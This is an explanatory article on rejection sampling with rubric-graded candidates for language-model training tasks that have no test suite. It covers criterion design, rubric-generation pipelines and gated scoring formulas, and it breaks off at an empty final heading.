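# Rubric-based rejection sampling for tasks without test suites

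## Choosing training examples by sampling and grading

In language model training, rejection sampling means drawing several answers to a task from a model and keeping only those that pass a check. Training a model on the kept answers is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For programming tasks, the check is usually a test suite, a set of programs that run a solution and report whether it behaves correctly. Many other tasks have no test suite. Since about 2025, developers have turned to rubrics for these tasks. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, that a second language model applies to each answer.

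### One round of the loop

A round starts with a set of tasks. The model samples n attempts, called candidates, at each task. For a chatbot, a candidate is a single answer. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as web search or a file editor, so its candidate is a whole run. The trainer saves the run's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output, which together are called a trajectory. Candidates for the same task differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures and reports that successful projects have sampled 10 to 30 or more candidates per task.

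The trainer then uses the check to grade every candidate and discards the failures, leaving a set of tasks paired with accepted answers. Ordinary supervised training on those pairs adjusts the model's parameters to make the accepted answers more probable given their tasks. The trained model can produce the candidates for another round. Giving the user the best candidate without training the model is called best-of-n sampling.

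The name "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it means sampling from a complicated distribution by drawing from a simpler one and discarding the draws that fail a test. Early uses in language modelling included OpenAI's WebGPT and Anthropic's first assistant models, which filtered answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning to learn from human feedback until the fourth version of the chat model, and then added reinforcement learning on top.

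Mathematics allowed a simpler check, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling, filtering and training several times with Google's PaLM 2 models. The larger model gained about six points of accuracy on a collection of competition problems. Training on the model's own accepted solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution each for the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suspect that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

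### What the accepted candidates teach

It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on text it already knew how to produce. The explanation is in what the check removes. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model answers task x with y, and p(x) for the probability that the check accepts a random candidate. The accepted candidates are then draws from this distribution:

q(y | x) = π(y | x) / p(x) if the check accepts y, and 0 otherwise.

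The accepted samples follow a distribution q, which is the model's own output distribution with the rejected outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Supervised training on samples from q moves the model's output distribution towards q.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give the argument as a short calculation. By the chain rule, the gradient of log p(x), which is the direction of parameter change that raises log p(x) fastest, equals the gradient of p(x) divided by p(x). Since p(x) is the sum of π(y | x) over all accepted answers, and the gradient of each π(y | x) is π(y | x) times the gradient of log π(y | x), the gradient of log p(x) is the average of the gradient of log π(y | x) over accepted candidates. The gradient of log π(y | x) is also the step that supervised training takes on the answer y,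 so training on accepted candidates is gradient ascent on log p(x), the logarithm of the pass probability. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same result as a theorem. The equality holds for candidates sampled from the current model. Training changes the model, so the old candidates stop meeting this condition, which is one reason to run another round.

An invented example shows how much the check affects what a model learns. Suppose the task is to write a memo explaining why a company's ledger and bank statement disagree. The model gives the true cause in 20% of candidates, a plausible false cause in 30%, and no cause in 50%. A check that only requires the memo to name a cause accepts half the candidates. A model trained to match q fully would then give the true cause 40% of the time and a false cause 60% of the time, doubling both rates. With the same tasks, model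 and training, a check that compares the stated cause with the underlying documents would leave only correct memos in q.

Two limits follow from the formula. A plain pass/fail check doesn't change the relative probabilities of the answers it accepts, so if the model writes one acceptable kind of memo nine times as often as another, the ratio is still nine to one under q. And if p(x) is zero, there are no accepted candidates and nothing to train on. Davis and Recht stress that the model must already succeed sometimes, and that no refinement of the algorithm removes this requirement. Trainers often avoid it by taking candidates from a stronger model, the teacher. The target is then the teacher's output distribution, restricted in the same way to answers that pass the check.

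### Why the method suited code

Singh and colleagues name, among the limitations of their method, its need for a reward function, ideally one that a computer can evaluate. Test suites meet that need. In the coding half of their experiment they drew 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems, roughly 150,000 programs a round, and ran each against the problem's test cases. Human reviewers could hardly have graded that many. Tests also pass any program that behaves correctly, however it is written, so the accepted set can include solutions nobody had thought of. (Tests have weaknesses of their own, which matter when comparing them with rubrics.)

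The same method also worked for agents that repair real software. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used about 25,000 trajectories from a teacher model, of which 61% ended in code that failed the tests. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 passing trajectories, and it solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source programs. Adding 5,000 failing trajectories to the training set lowered the figure to 28.5%.

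In the same experiments, training only on failing trajectories still raised the model's score from 7.0% to 27.7%. Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher, whether or not its trajectories passed the tests, and the test filter added about three points. Any claim that a test or rubric filter helps needs a similar comparison with unfiltered data.

### Work that no program can grade

The reconciliation memo is a useful case because a script can check part of it. A script can confirm that the listed items add up to the difference between the ledger and bank balances. It is much harder to check by script whether an item described as a deposit in transit is one, or is a duplicate entry of the same amount. A script also cannot check whether the memo will show the reader which entries need correcting.

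A legal draft is hard to grade. A clause that limits a supplier's liability could be worded in hundreds of acceptable ways, so comparing the draft with a model answer gives only weak evidence of its quality. Whether the clause protects the client depends on the governing law, the rest of the contract and how a court would read it. A research report is hard to grade for similar reasons. An open question has no answer key, and someone has to read the cited sources to check whether they support the sentences that cite them.

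A rubric splits such a judgement into smaller ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, in which each criterion can be evaluated independently and reproducibly. For the memo, the criteria might be that every reconciling item refers to a document in the file, that the items sum to the difference, and that the memo separates timing differences from errors. The language model that decides whether a candidate meets a criterion is called the judge. An agent judge can check the memo's references by opening the files and running scripts, whereas a judge that only reads text would have to assume they are correct.

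### Rubrics as Rewards

The work that put rubrics forward as a training signal where no automatic check exists is by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each task has k criteria. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and the judge returns cⱼ = 1 if the answer meets it and cⱼ = 0 if not. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

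Dividing by the sum of the weights makes scores comparable between tasks with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues remark that automatic checking is a special case of this formula. The rubric then has a single criterion (k = 1) with weight w₁ = 1, and a program grades c₁ by checking for an exact match with the known answer or by running the test cases. The formula returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

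One of their medical tasks is to determine how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents but recommends only about 150, because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one, and one "pitfall" about the risk of overcorrection. In the experiments, these labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, for a total of 5.3. An answer that recommended 400 milliequivalents but met every criterion except the dose would score 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. A weighted average lets a good explanation offset a wrong dose, so many rubrics make some criteria hard gates, and a candidate that fails one is rejected regardless of its score.

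To test the idea, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, training with rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

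Those headline gains come from a variant in which the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one overall rating, without using the formula. Training with the weighted sum also improved on the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. Reference answers improved the results considerably too. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench questions, training with the plain 1-to-10 judge led to a score of 23.9%, and training with a judge that could compare each answer with a reference led to 31.7%. Rubrics written without references led to 32.0%, and rubrics written from references led to 35.9%. GPT-4o-mini judged the medical answers in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's biases as a judge. The science test avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, and the gain there was smaller.

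### Selecting candidates and rewarding them

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses the rubric score as a reward in reinforcement learning, as does much of the research on rubrics. Rejection sampling instead keeps only the candidates that score at or above a threshold, and the rejected candidates have no influence on the model. In reinforcement learning, every candidate affects the model. GRPO, the algorithm used in the paper, samples a group of candidates for one task, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes candidates above the mean more probable and those below it less probable. The updated model generates the next group, and this cycle often repeats hundreds of times in one training run.

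Results from reinforcement learning are therefore evidence that rubric scores carry information about quality, but they do not directly show that candidates above a given threshold make good training data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes one advantage that selection has in principle. Training only on good answers has a bounded objective and stays stable, whereas lowering the probability of bad answers can continue without limit and wreck a model.

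Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, tried both uses with the same kind of rubric. For selection they kept the highest-scoring candidate for each task, provided it cleared the threshold. Their results for a 14-billion-parameter model were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Selection | Reinforcement learning | Selection, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical) | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
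| ArenaHard V2 (chat) | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| CreateWriting V3 (fiction and other creative writing) | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 |

Reinforcement learning does much better than training on the selected answers, except in creative writing, but the comparison is not closely controlled. The selected answers came from several other models and formed one set of 30,000 for all subjects, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own candidates and ran separately for each subject.

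*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning under more closely matched conditions. Both methods used the same tasks (counting puzzles with one integer answer), the same checking program and, in two of three comparisons, the same number of candidates. GRPO finished 8 to 11 points ahead of a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Two further rounds with fresh candidates closed about 30% of the gap in the one setting where Chaudhry tried them. The study covers one small model on one synthetic task, and rejection sampling was at a disadvantage because only 595 of the 7,961 answers it accepted on the mixed-difficulty tasks came from the hard ones, where GRPO gained most.

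An earlier study, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It drew new candidates at every iteration, using a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Training only on accepted answers averaged 52.3%, or 56.1% with a correction for candidates generated by a slightly older version of the model, while GRPO averaged 56.3%. This approach improved faster than GRPO at first, then fell behind as the model's answers became less varied. Neither study used a rubric, and the freshness of the candidates probably explains part of their disagreement.

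Developers often combine rejection sampling with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, places rejection-sampling fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. The combination does not always help. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on agents that write long research reports, the developers sampled trajectories from their own model and kept those scoring above 0.6 on both rubric coverage and citation precision. Training on these improved the supervised model, but reinforcement learning produced a better model when it started from the checkpoint before that step, and the final run used the earlier checkpoint.

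## How a rubric for one task is written

Selection and reinforcement learning both depend on criteria written for each task. Experts are expensive and a training set needs thousands of rubrics, so a language model usually writes them. The model's prompt always includes the task and, depending on the method, may also include a reference answer, source files or sampled attempts. These additions largely determine which requirements the model can find.

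### What makes a criterion usable

A usable criterion tests one thing. Suppose a rubric requires the reconciliation memo to "list every reconciling item and explain its cause", and a memo lists all the items but explains only half. A judge who must answer yes or no has to ignore either the complete list or the missing explanations, and two judges may choose differently. Splitting the criterion in two avoids the problem. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, also describes the opposite fault, in which several criteria test the same requirement and a candidate is penalized several times for one mistake.

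The judge must be able to decide each criterion from the evidence it is given. It can check that "every reconciling item cites a document in the file", but "the analysis is thorough" leaves it to set its own standard. Even wording that looks precise can be ambiguous. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. One criterion in the rubric is that no other sheet is modified. If an attempt restyles a header on another sheet without changing any values, the verdict depends on what the judge thinks "modified" means. Hasanbeig and colleagues look for such criteria by grading the same attempt repeatedly and checking whether the verdict changes.

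A criterion should also follow from the request. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of criteria that don't. They built 12 synthetic cloud-computing environments with planted security weaknesses, then wrote 24 correct reports on them and 48 reports with one flaw each. A report had to pass every check. Hand-written checks passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports, while model-written checks passed 2 to 8%. Both sets rejected all the flawed reports. The model-written checks required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge changed the results by only a few points, though all three judges were Claude models. In rejection sampling, the model-written checks would discard nearly every good candidate. The few reports kept would be those that happened to include the unrequested advice, so the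 trained model would learn to add it.

A rubric should let different good answers pass. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a fair rubric for a request to write Python code that reads a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). The rubric awards points for correct parsing and for handling commas inside quotation marks, but does not require a particular library, which would be fair only if the user had asked for it. Hasanbeig and colleagues found a real case in a task to audit a financial workbook and, among other things, replace typed-in values with formulas where appropriate. The reference solution had the constant 0.053 in one cell, and a model's submission linked that cell to a debt schedule that gives the same number. The benchmark's own checking program, which compares cells with the reference, counted the link among 46 unwanted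 changes and failed the submission. A rubric with a criterion that accepted equivalent links gave the submission full marks.

Finally, the criteria should separate candidates. A criterion that every candidate meets doesn't help choose between them, and it makes the threshold easier to reach. If such criteria carry half the weight in a rubric and the threshold is 0.6, a candidate needs only a fifth of the remaining weight to be kept. These criteria may still be worth keeping, since every attempt in the sample may meet a safety requirement that the next one might violate.

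### RubricHub

A model that sees only the question often writes criteria that would suit almost any answer to almost any question. Li and colleagues call this rubric drift. Their RubricHub pipeline, which produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions, first tries to prevent it by giving the model a reference answer and a set of principles along with the question. The principles tell the model to cover the explicit and implicit requirements, test one dimension per criterion, avoid vague words such as "good", and ask only for what a judge can verify. The model then writes between 3 and 25 criteria, each with a weight of up to 10.

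The reference answer makes the criteria more specific, but if it contains a safety note or formatting pattern that the question did not ask for, the prompt instructs the model to write criteria that enforce it. For a medical question, these criteria may capture something a careful doctor would say unasked, but for other tasks they can easily make unrequested content a requirement, which is the fault that Asgari and colleagues measured.

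Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write rubrics for the same question, and the next stage merges them. One rubric may include a requirement that another omits. The merging prompt allows two criteria to be combined only when their meaning, required action and scope are identical. This preserves detail but leaves some overlap. For example, "verify code compiles" and "verify code compiles without warnings" both stay, so code that does not compile loses points twice.

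The last stage makes the rubric harder. A model compares two answers that scored well on the merged rubric and adds stricter criteria that the better answer should pass and the other should fail. For example, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a criterion about whether the code handles a particular edge case in linear time. The finished rubrics for writing and medicine have more than 30 criteria on average, and even Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, scores only about 0.6 on the dataset.

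One published sample concerns a patient whose foot turns red when it touches the floor, weeks after ankle surgery. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining that circulation changes and gravity are the likely cause, 10 for listing warning signs such as calf tenderness or fever, and 5 for saying that physical therapy should improve the circulation. These criteria are specific and mostly easy to check. But another gives 8 points for describing how gravity makes blood pool in the lowered foot and contrasting this with raising the foot. It overlaps with the first criterion and tests two things at once. Another 6 points go to "calm reassurance", which is largely a matter of opinion. The model evidently did not follow all the principles stated in the prompt.

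Li and colleagues also tested what each stage contributes, by adding the stages one at a time and training a 14-billion-parameter model with the resulting rubrics:

| Rubric-writing method | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, writing directly | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + principles and reference answer | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| + hardening | 66.2 | 79.5 |

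Each of the three stages improved results on both medical benchmarks, but most of the benefit did not depend on them. On HealthBench, rubrics from the simplest method improved on the untrained model by 38 points, and the three stages together added another 5. The table doesn't show the separate effects of the principles and the reference answers, because both were added in the same step.

These scores come from reinforcement learning. Hardening might matter more in rejection sampling, because choosing the best of several good candidates requires the kind of distinction it adds. The RubricHub experiments did not test this.

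The researchers found a larger effect when they rewrote the rubrics for the questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used. On the same questions, training with the old rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 47.7, and training with the new ones gave 62.1. The new rubrics came from later models, so the method may not account for the whole gain.

### GraphForge

A medical question may give the rubric writer everything they need in a few sentences, but the right answer to an office task depends on the contents of files. *GraphForge* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) therefore collects the files first and derives both the task and the rubric from them.

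The process starts with an occupation and a typical piece of work from O*NET, an American database of occupations. A search agent finds a suitable public case and downloads real documents, such as corporate filings, in their original formats. Each file has a hidden role. Core files are the basis for the main calculation or decision, and supporting files give policy or background. "Confusers" look relevant but don't apply, and "ambient" files reproduce the clutter of real folders.

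A model then builds an evidence graph. Each node records a file, a fact in it and the part that fact plays in the task. An edge joins facts that have to be compared, reconciled or combined. From this graph the model writes the task, a list of deliverables and the rubric. Every positive criterion specifies:

- the deliverable it applies to and the requirement
- the expected value or calculation
- its weight
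- the nodes, and therefore the files, that settle it
- a procedure for checking it

In the memo example, a criterion might require the memo to identify a $4,200 deposit as a duplicate entry. It would point to the two ledger lines and the single bank-statement line, and include instructions to compare their dates and amounts. The agent doing the task sees only the request and the files. Only the judge also gets the pointers, so the task statement does not reveal the solution. The graph may contain errors, so Su and colleagues require every claim in it to be recoverable from the original files.

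Some faults show up only when an agent tries the task. A strong model attempts it once, and a revision agent then reads the files, the graph, the task, the rubric and the attempt. It checks whether the request is natural and feasible, whether the files support the required figures, whether each criterion points to the right evidence, and whether the checking instructions are enough. It rewrites only what is wrong. If the task's wording changes, the strong model tries again. If only the rubric changes, the judge grades the old attempt against the new rubric.

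Su and colleagues began with 3,638 tasks that had their files in place. They could reuse the first attempt for 2,967 (82%). They admitted 2,153 tasks (59%) to the training set, requiring each to have an attempt that scored above 0.90.

The other 41% are hard to interpret because an attempt can score below 0.90 if the agent did poor work, the task was unclear, or a criterion was wrong. The threshold removes the attempt in all three cases. The same model, GLM-5.2, built the graph, wrote the rubric, revised it, made the attempt and judged it. If it consistently misreads a certain kind of table, the error can pass through every stage and produce a high score.

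### Criteria that stay informative

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates each rubric from the task text alone, before any answers exist. A small model sorts the task into one of six types, such as exact reasoning, decision support or creative writing. GPT-5 then writes weighted criteria from a shared prompt, with extra guidance for that type.

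The shared prompt includes an instruction, which Weng and colleagues call "anti-saturation", that most criteria should not soon become a "yes" for every candidate. As training goes on, candidates begin to satisfy the obvious demands, so a rubric that checks whether a story has dialogue and an ending gives them all the same score. The prompt still allows a few "gate" criteria for answers in the wrong language or format, and "core" criteria for whether the answer does what the task requires. It gives the most emphasis to "resolution" criteria, which distinguish between answers that are already acceptable.

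Resolution criteria usually test how the parts of an answer relate to each other. For a decision memo, a shallow criterion would be whether it lists risks, and a better one would be whether the comparison of options supports the recommendation. In a story, the judge might check whether a quarrel changes how the characters behave later. A model can't satisfy such criteria just by inserting the right keywords. But they are harder to judge, because deciding whether an argument supports its conclusion takes more understanding than spotting a list of risks. An instruction that makes a rubric more discriminating may therefore also make the judge's verdicts less reliable.

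Weng and colleagues did not test this instruction separately, and they say they did not systematically study ways of writing rubrics. They did test the finished rubrics on RewardBench v2, which measures whether a scorer prefers better answers. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the rubrics alone scored 77.0, a single overall rating scored 80.0, and a combination of the two scored 84.7. With the weaker Qwen3-30B as the judge, the rubrics scored 72.2 and the overall rating scored 66.3. Rubrics written from the task alone therefore contain useful information, but a strong judge's overall rating also reflects qualities that the rubrics leave out.

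### Criteria from attempts that differ

RubricCraft, a method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, looks for missing criteria by comparing attempts. In their example of the Total column, one attempt enters a formula in each row and another pastes in the same numbers. Both satisfy the criterion that every total must equal the sum of its row, but only the formulas will update if the user later corrects a monthly figure. The rubric has no criterion about that. Comparing the two workbooks makes the omission obvious, though it is easy to miss when reading the rubric.

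Three agents carry out this comparison in rounds. A grading agent records a verdict and the evidence for each criterion on each attempt. An analyst agent looks for differences between attempts that no criterion covers, and for criteria that fail attempts that meet the request. A third agent edits the rubric, and the process repeats until the rubric passes its checks or the rounds run out. The attempts should vary in quality as well as approach, since a uniformly strong set would reveal little.

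Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. They counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched the reference solution. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the 312 wrong outputs, while rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the input workbook passed 42.6%. RubricCraft's rubrics failed none of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's own program accepts, whereas the simpler rubrics failed 2.6% of them.

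This result doesn't support learning from differences between attempts, because the rubrics in that comparison used only one attempt per task. Their first drafts also did about as well as the repaired versions, passing 32.7% of one model's wrong outputs compared with 32.1% after repair. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the gain to a better writing prompt and to showing the writer how the reference solution differed from the input workbook. Many tasks without a test suite also lack a reference solution, so the writer often won't have that comparison.

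The evidence about differing attempts comes from a smaller experiment in which the agents repaired the first drafts using the outputs of all three models. They changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that the check against a single attempt had accepted. Reviewer agents examined 19 of those 20 and judged that 11 changes made the rubric better, 4 made no difference and 4 made it worse. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so strong disagreement between attempts and a rubric can indicate a faulty reference.

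The overall error rate did not improve. Rubrics repaired in this way passed 40.6% of one model's wrong outputs, compared with 32.1% for those repaired on a single attempt. Part of the increase comes from faulty references that mark some correct outputs as wrong, but part is real, because some repairs led the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made.

### Requirements that every attempt misses

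The main weakness of writing criteria from sampled answers is that the criteria can miss a mistake all the answers share. If eight memos all list a duplicate entry as a deposit in transit, comparing them won't reveal the need to check for duplicates. RubricHub's hardening stage has the same limitation when both of its strong answers omit the same thing. This matters especially in rejection sampling, because every candidate with the shared mistake can be accepted, and training then makes the mistake more likely.

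Writing the rubric from the task alone avoids this dependence on the samples, but models are not very good at it. Chen and colleagues compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers and found that using the human ones raised the accuracy of judgements by 27% on average. The model-written rubrics tended to emphasise format and length and neglect unstated requirements, such as whether the task was feasible. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), the human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for clarification, while the model-written one focuses on a calculation that rests on assumptions.

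Comparing samples can also lead the writer to add requirements that aren't in the request. *C2* (2026) describes a rubric generator that occasionally went beyond the request to distinguish answers more sharply. A difference between two answers may be a matter of taste, so the writer has to check it against the request before making it a criterion.

*Rubricon* (2026) uses completeness probing to find omissions in a rubric without relying on the samples. A model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion in the current rubric. A second prompt then has a model list specific facts, caveats or steps that the answer lacks but a careful expert would have included. Such omissions let bad answers through. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows an example in which a factual error went unchecked because the rubric lacked an essential criterion.

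One objection to completeness probing is that the model supplies its own idea of what an expert would want. Asgari and colleagues asked models to review rubrics for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds. In one series, the share of correct reports that passed a hand-written rubric fell from 97% to 6%, mostly because the reviewing model kept adding requirements for advice on fixing the weaknesses. Completeness probing is a different procedure and may do better, but its suggestions also need checking against the request.

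A small number of human judgements helped much more. Asgari and colleagues began with a model-written rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports. They showed the model 36 reports labelled pass or fail, and after one revision the rubric passed 81 to 83% of correct reports while still catching the flawed ones. The revision also added a broad criterion that asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the environment. With this criterion, the rubric caught every report that left out a weakness its author had not known about, while the hand-written rubric caught none of them. The judge could apply the criterion because it had a full inventory of the environment, but a model later deleted the criterion because it sounded vague.

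The expected value in a criterion can also come from a source document, such as a ledger or a filing, as in GraphForge. The criterion can then be correct even if every attempt fails it. An agent that writes a rubric for a programming task can get the same benefit by exploring the code repository. Attempts are still useful for finding ambiguous wording and valid alternatives, but their agreement is weak evidence that the rubric is complete, especially when they all come from the same model.

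## Combining hard gates with soft criteria in one score

A judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the trainer has to combine these verdicts into one decision about the candidate. The simplest method is to add them up, but then several small merits can outweigh a serious fault. Most other formulas are designed to prevent this.

An invented example shows how they differ. A model has to write a memo that reconciles a supplier's invoices with a company's ledger. Three criteria are essential: the file opens, the total is correct, and the memo contains no invented invoice. Four others concern quality: the memo explains every discrepancy (4 points), separates timing differences from errors (3), says which entries need correcting (2) and fits on one page (1). The model produces three memos:

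- Memo A meets the essential criteria and earns 6 of the 10 quality points. It explains the discrepancies and says what to correct, but it mixes timing differences with errors and runs to two pages.
- Memo B accounts for part of the difference with an invoice that doesn't exist. It meets every other criterion, so it earns all 10 quality points.
- Memo C meets the essential criteria and earns 9 quality points, losing one for its length.

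### Weighted sums and penalties

The usual formula is the weighted share of criteria met, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Suppose each essential criterion weighs 3, for a total of 19 points. A scores (9 + 6) / 19 = 0.79, B scores (6 + 10) / 19 = 0.84 and C scores (9 + 9) / 19 = 0.95. A trainer who keeps the highest-scoring memo for each task would choose C. But if the model had not produced C, the trainer would keep B, and training would make invented invoices more likely.

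*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the general problem that points from easy criteria can make up for points lost on a critical one. Heavier weights solve this only if each essential criterion is worth more than all the quality criteria combined. With 11 points for each essential criterion, A would score 0.91 and B 0.74, which is the right order. But C would score 0.98, so the gap between the mediocre memo (A) and the very good one (C) would shrink from 0.16 to 0.07.

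Weights can also mislead when the judge gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that two criteria with equal weights can affect the combined score unequally. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to a correct total and a clear explanation. The judge typically gives 0.9 for a correct total and 0.1 for a wrong one, but 0.6 for a clear explanation and 0.4 for an unclear one. A correct total then adds four times as much to the combined score as a clear explanation does.

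A rubric can also subtract points for things a candidate should not do. Su and colleagues score GraphForge trajectories this way:

Q = (Σ wₖaₖ − Σ λⱼvⱼ) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of a positive criterion and aₖ is the fraction of it that the candidate has met, so a half-finished table can earn half its points. Each λⱼ is the penalty for a violation, and vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds evidence of that violation and 0 if not. Only positive weights appear in the denominator, so a perfect candidate scores 1. Penalties can bring a bad candidate's score below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a similar formula that replaces negative results with zero. This makes no difference to rejection sampling, because a score of zero or less would fall below any useful threshold.

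Suppose the memo's rubric deducts 3 points for the invented invoice. The positive criteria now total 16 points, so A scores 12/16 = 0.75 and B scores (16 − 3)/16 = 0.81. B still wins, and A would win only if the penalty exceeded 4 points. Whether a penalty excludes a trajectory also depends on the threshold. At GraphForge's 0.90, any penalty worth at least a tenth of the positive weight was enough.

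### Multiplying by a gate

A hard gate removes the need to tune the penalty. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, uses the formula

score = G × (Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ),

where vᵢ is 1 or 0 for each criterion and G is 1 if the candidate meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. Part of the benchmark's code instead subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and replaces negative results with zero. The result is the same, because the weighted share can never exceed 1. A gate is in effect a penalty as large as the highest possible score.

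In the memo example, the three essential criteria become gates and only the quality points count towards the soft score:

| Memo | Gates passed | Quality points | Flat weighted sum | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.79 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 0.84 | 0 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The trainer still ranks C first, but A is now second. If the model had produced only B, the trainer would keep nothing for this task.

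*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) applies the same formula to a machining task. An agent writes instructions for a cutting machine, and a simulation checks whether the tool would collide with something or gouge the part. If it would, the score is zero, however closely the simulated part matches the reference. Otherwise, the score is 0.70 times the share of the surface within 0.3 millimetres of the reference, plus 0.30 times the share within 2 millimetres.

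Some gates allow small failures. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The total becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. A single essential criterion in that range does not trigger the gate.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, has an intermediate category called a blocker. A failed gate sets the score to zero, but a failed blocker only caps it, for example at 0.60. The benchmark uses a cap because pass/fail grading would squeeze most models into a narrow band of scores, while plain partial credit would let a change score well without an essential property. In rejection sampling, a blocker's effect depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, a cap of 0.60 rejects the candidate just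 as a gate would, but at 0.5 the candidate can still enter the training set.

### Checking the layers in order

The gated formula doesn't set the order in which to check the criteria. Checking whether a file opens takes a fraction of a second, whereas an agent judge may use thousands of tokens to compare a memo with its sources, so it makes sense to run the quick checks first and stop when one fails.

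OpenEnv's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for an open-source library of training environments, shows how to build a scorer that combines hard gates with soft criteria from three components. WeightedSum combines several scores using weights that must sum to 1. Gate returns zero if a score is below a set threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. Sequential runs its components in order and stops, returning zero, if one of them returns zero. In the tutorial's example for code, a program must first compile and then pass at least half the tests before it receives a weighted score, with 70% of the weight on the tests and 30% on style.

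For the memo, the order might be:

1. A script checks that the file opens.
2. A script recomputes the total.
3. An agent judge looks up every invoice in the source files.
4. The judge scores the four quality criteria.

Memo B would fail at step 3, so the judge would never score its quality. Its total score would be zero whatever the order of the checks, so this order saves money without changing which candidates survive. The disadvantage is that rejected memos get no scores on the later criteria.

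Another example in the OpenEnv tutorial puts the compilation gate inside a weighted sum with a weight of 0.2, so a program that doesn't compile loses a fifth of the available score but can still earn points for style. Sequential has a similar weakness because it stops only at exactly zero, so a graded score of 0.01 passes unless a Gate turns it into zero first.

GraphForge also checks candidates in layers. Scripts first confirm that the required files exist in readable formats and contain the required sheets and formulas. The agent judge then calculates Q. A final filter discards trajectories with faulty tool use, such as repeated calls or a high failure rate.

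### Interlock's acceptance rule

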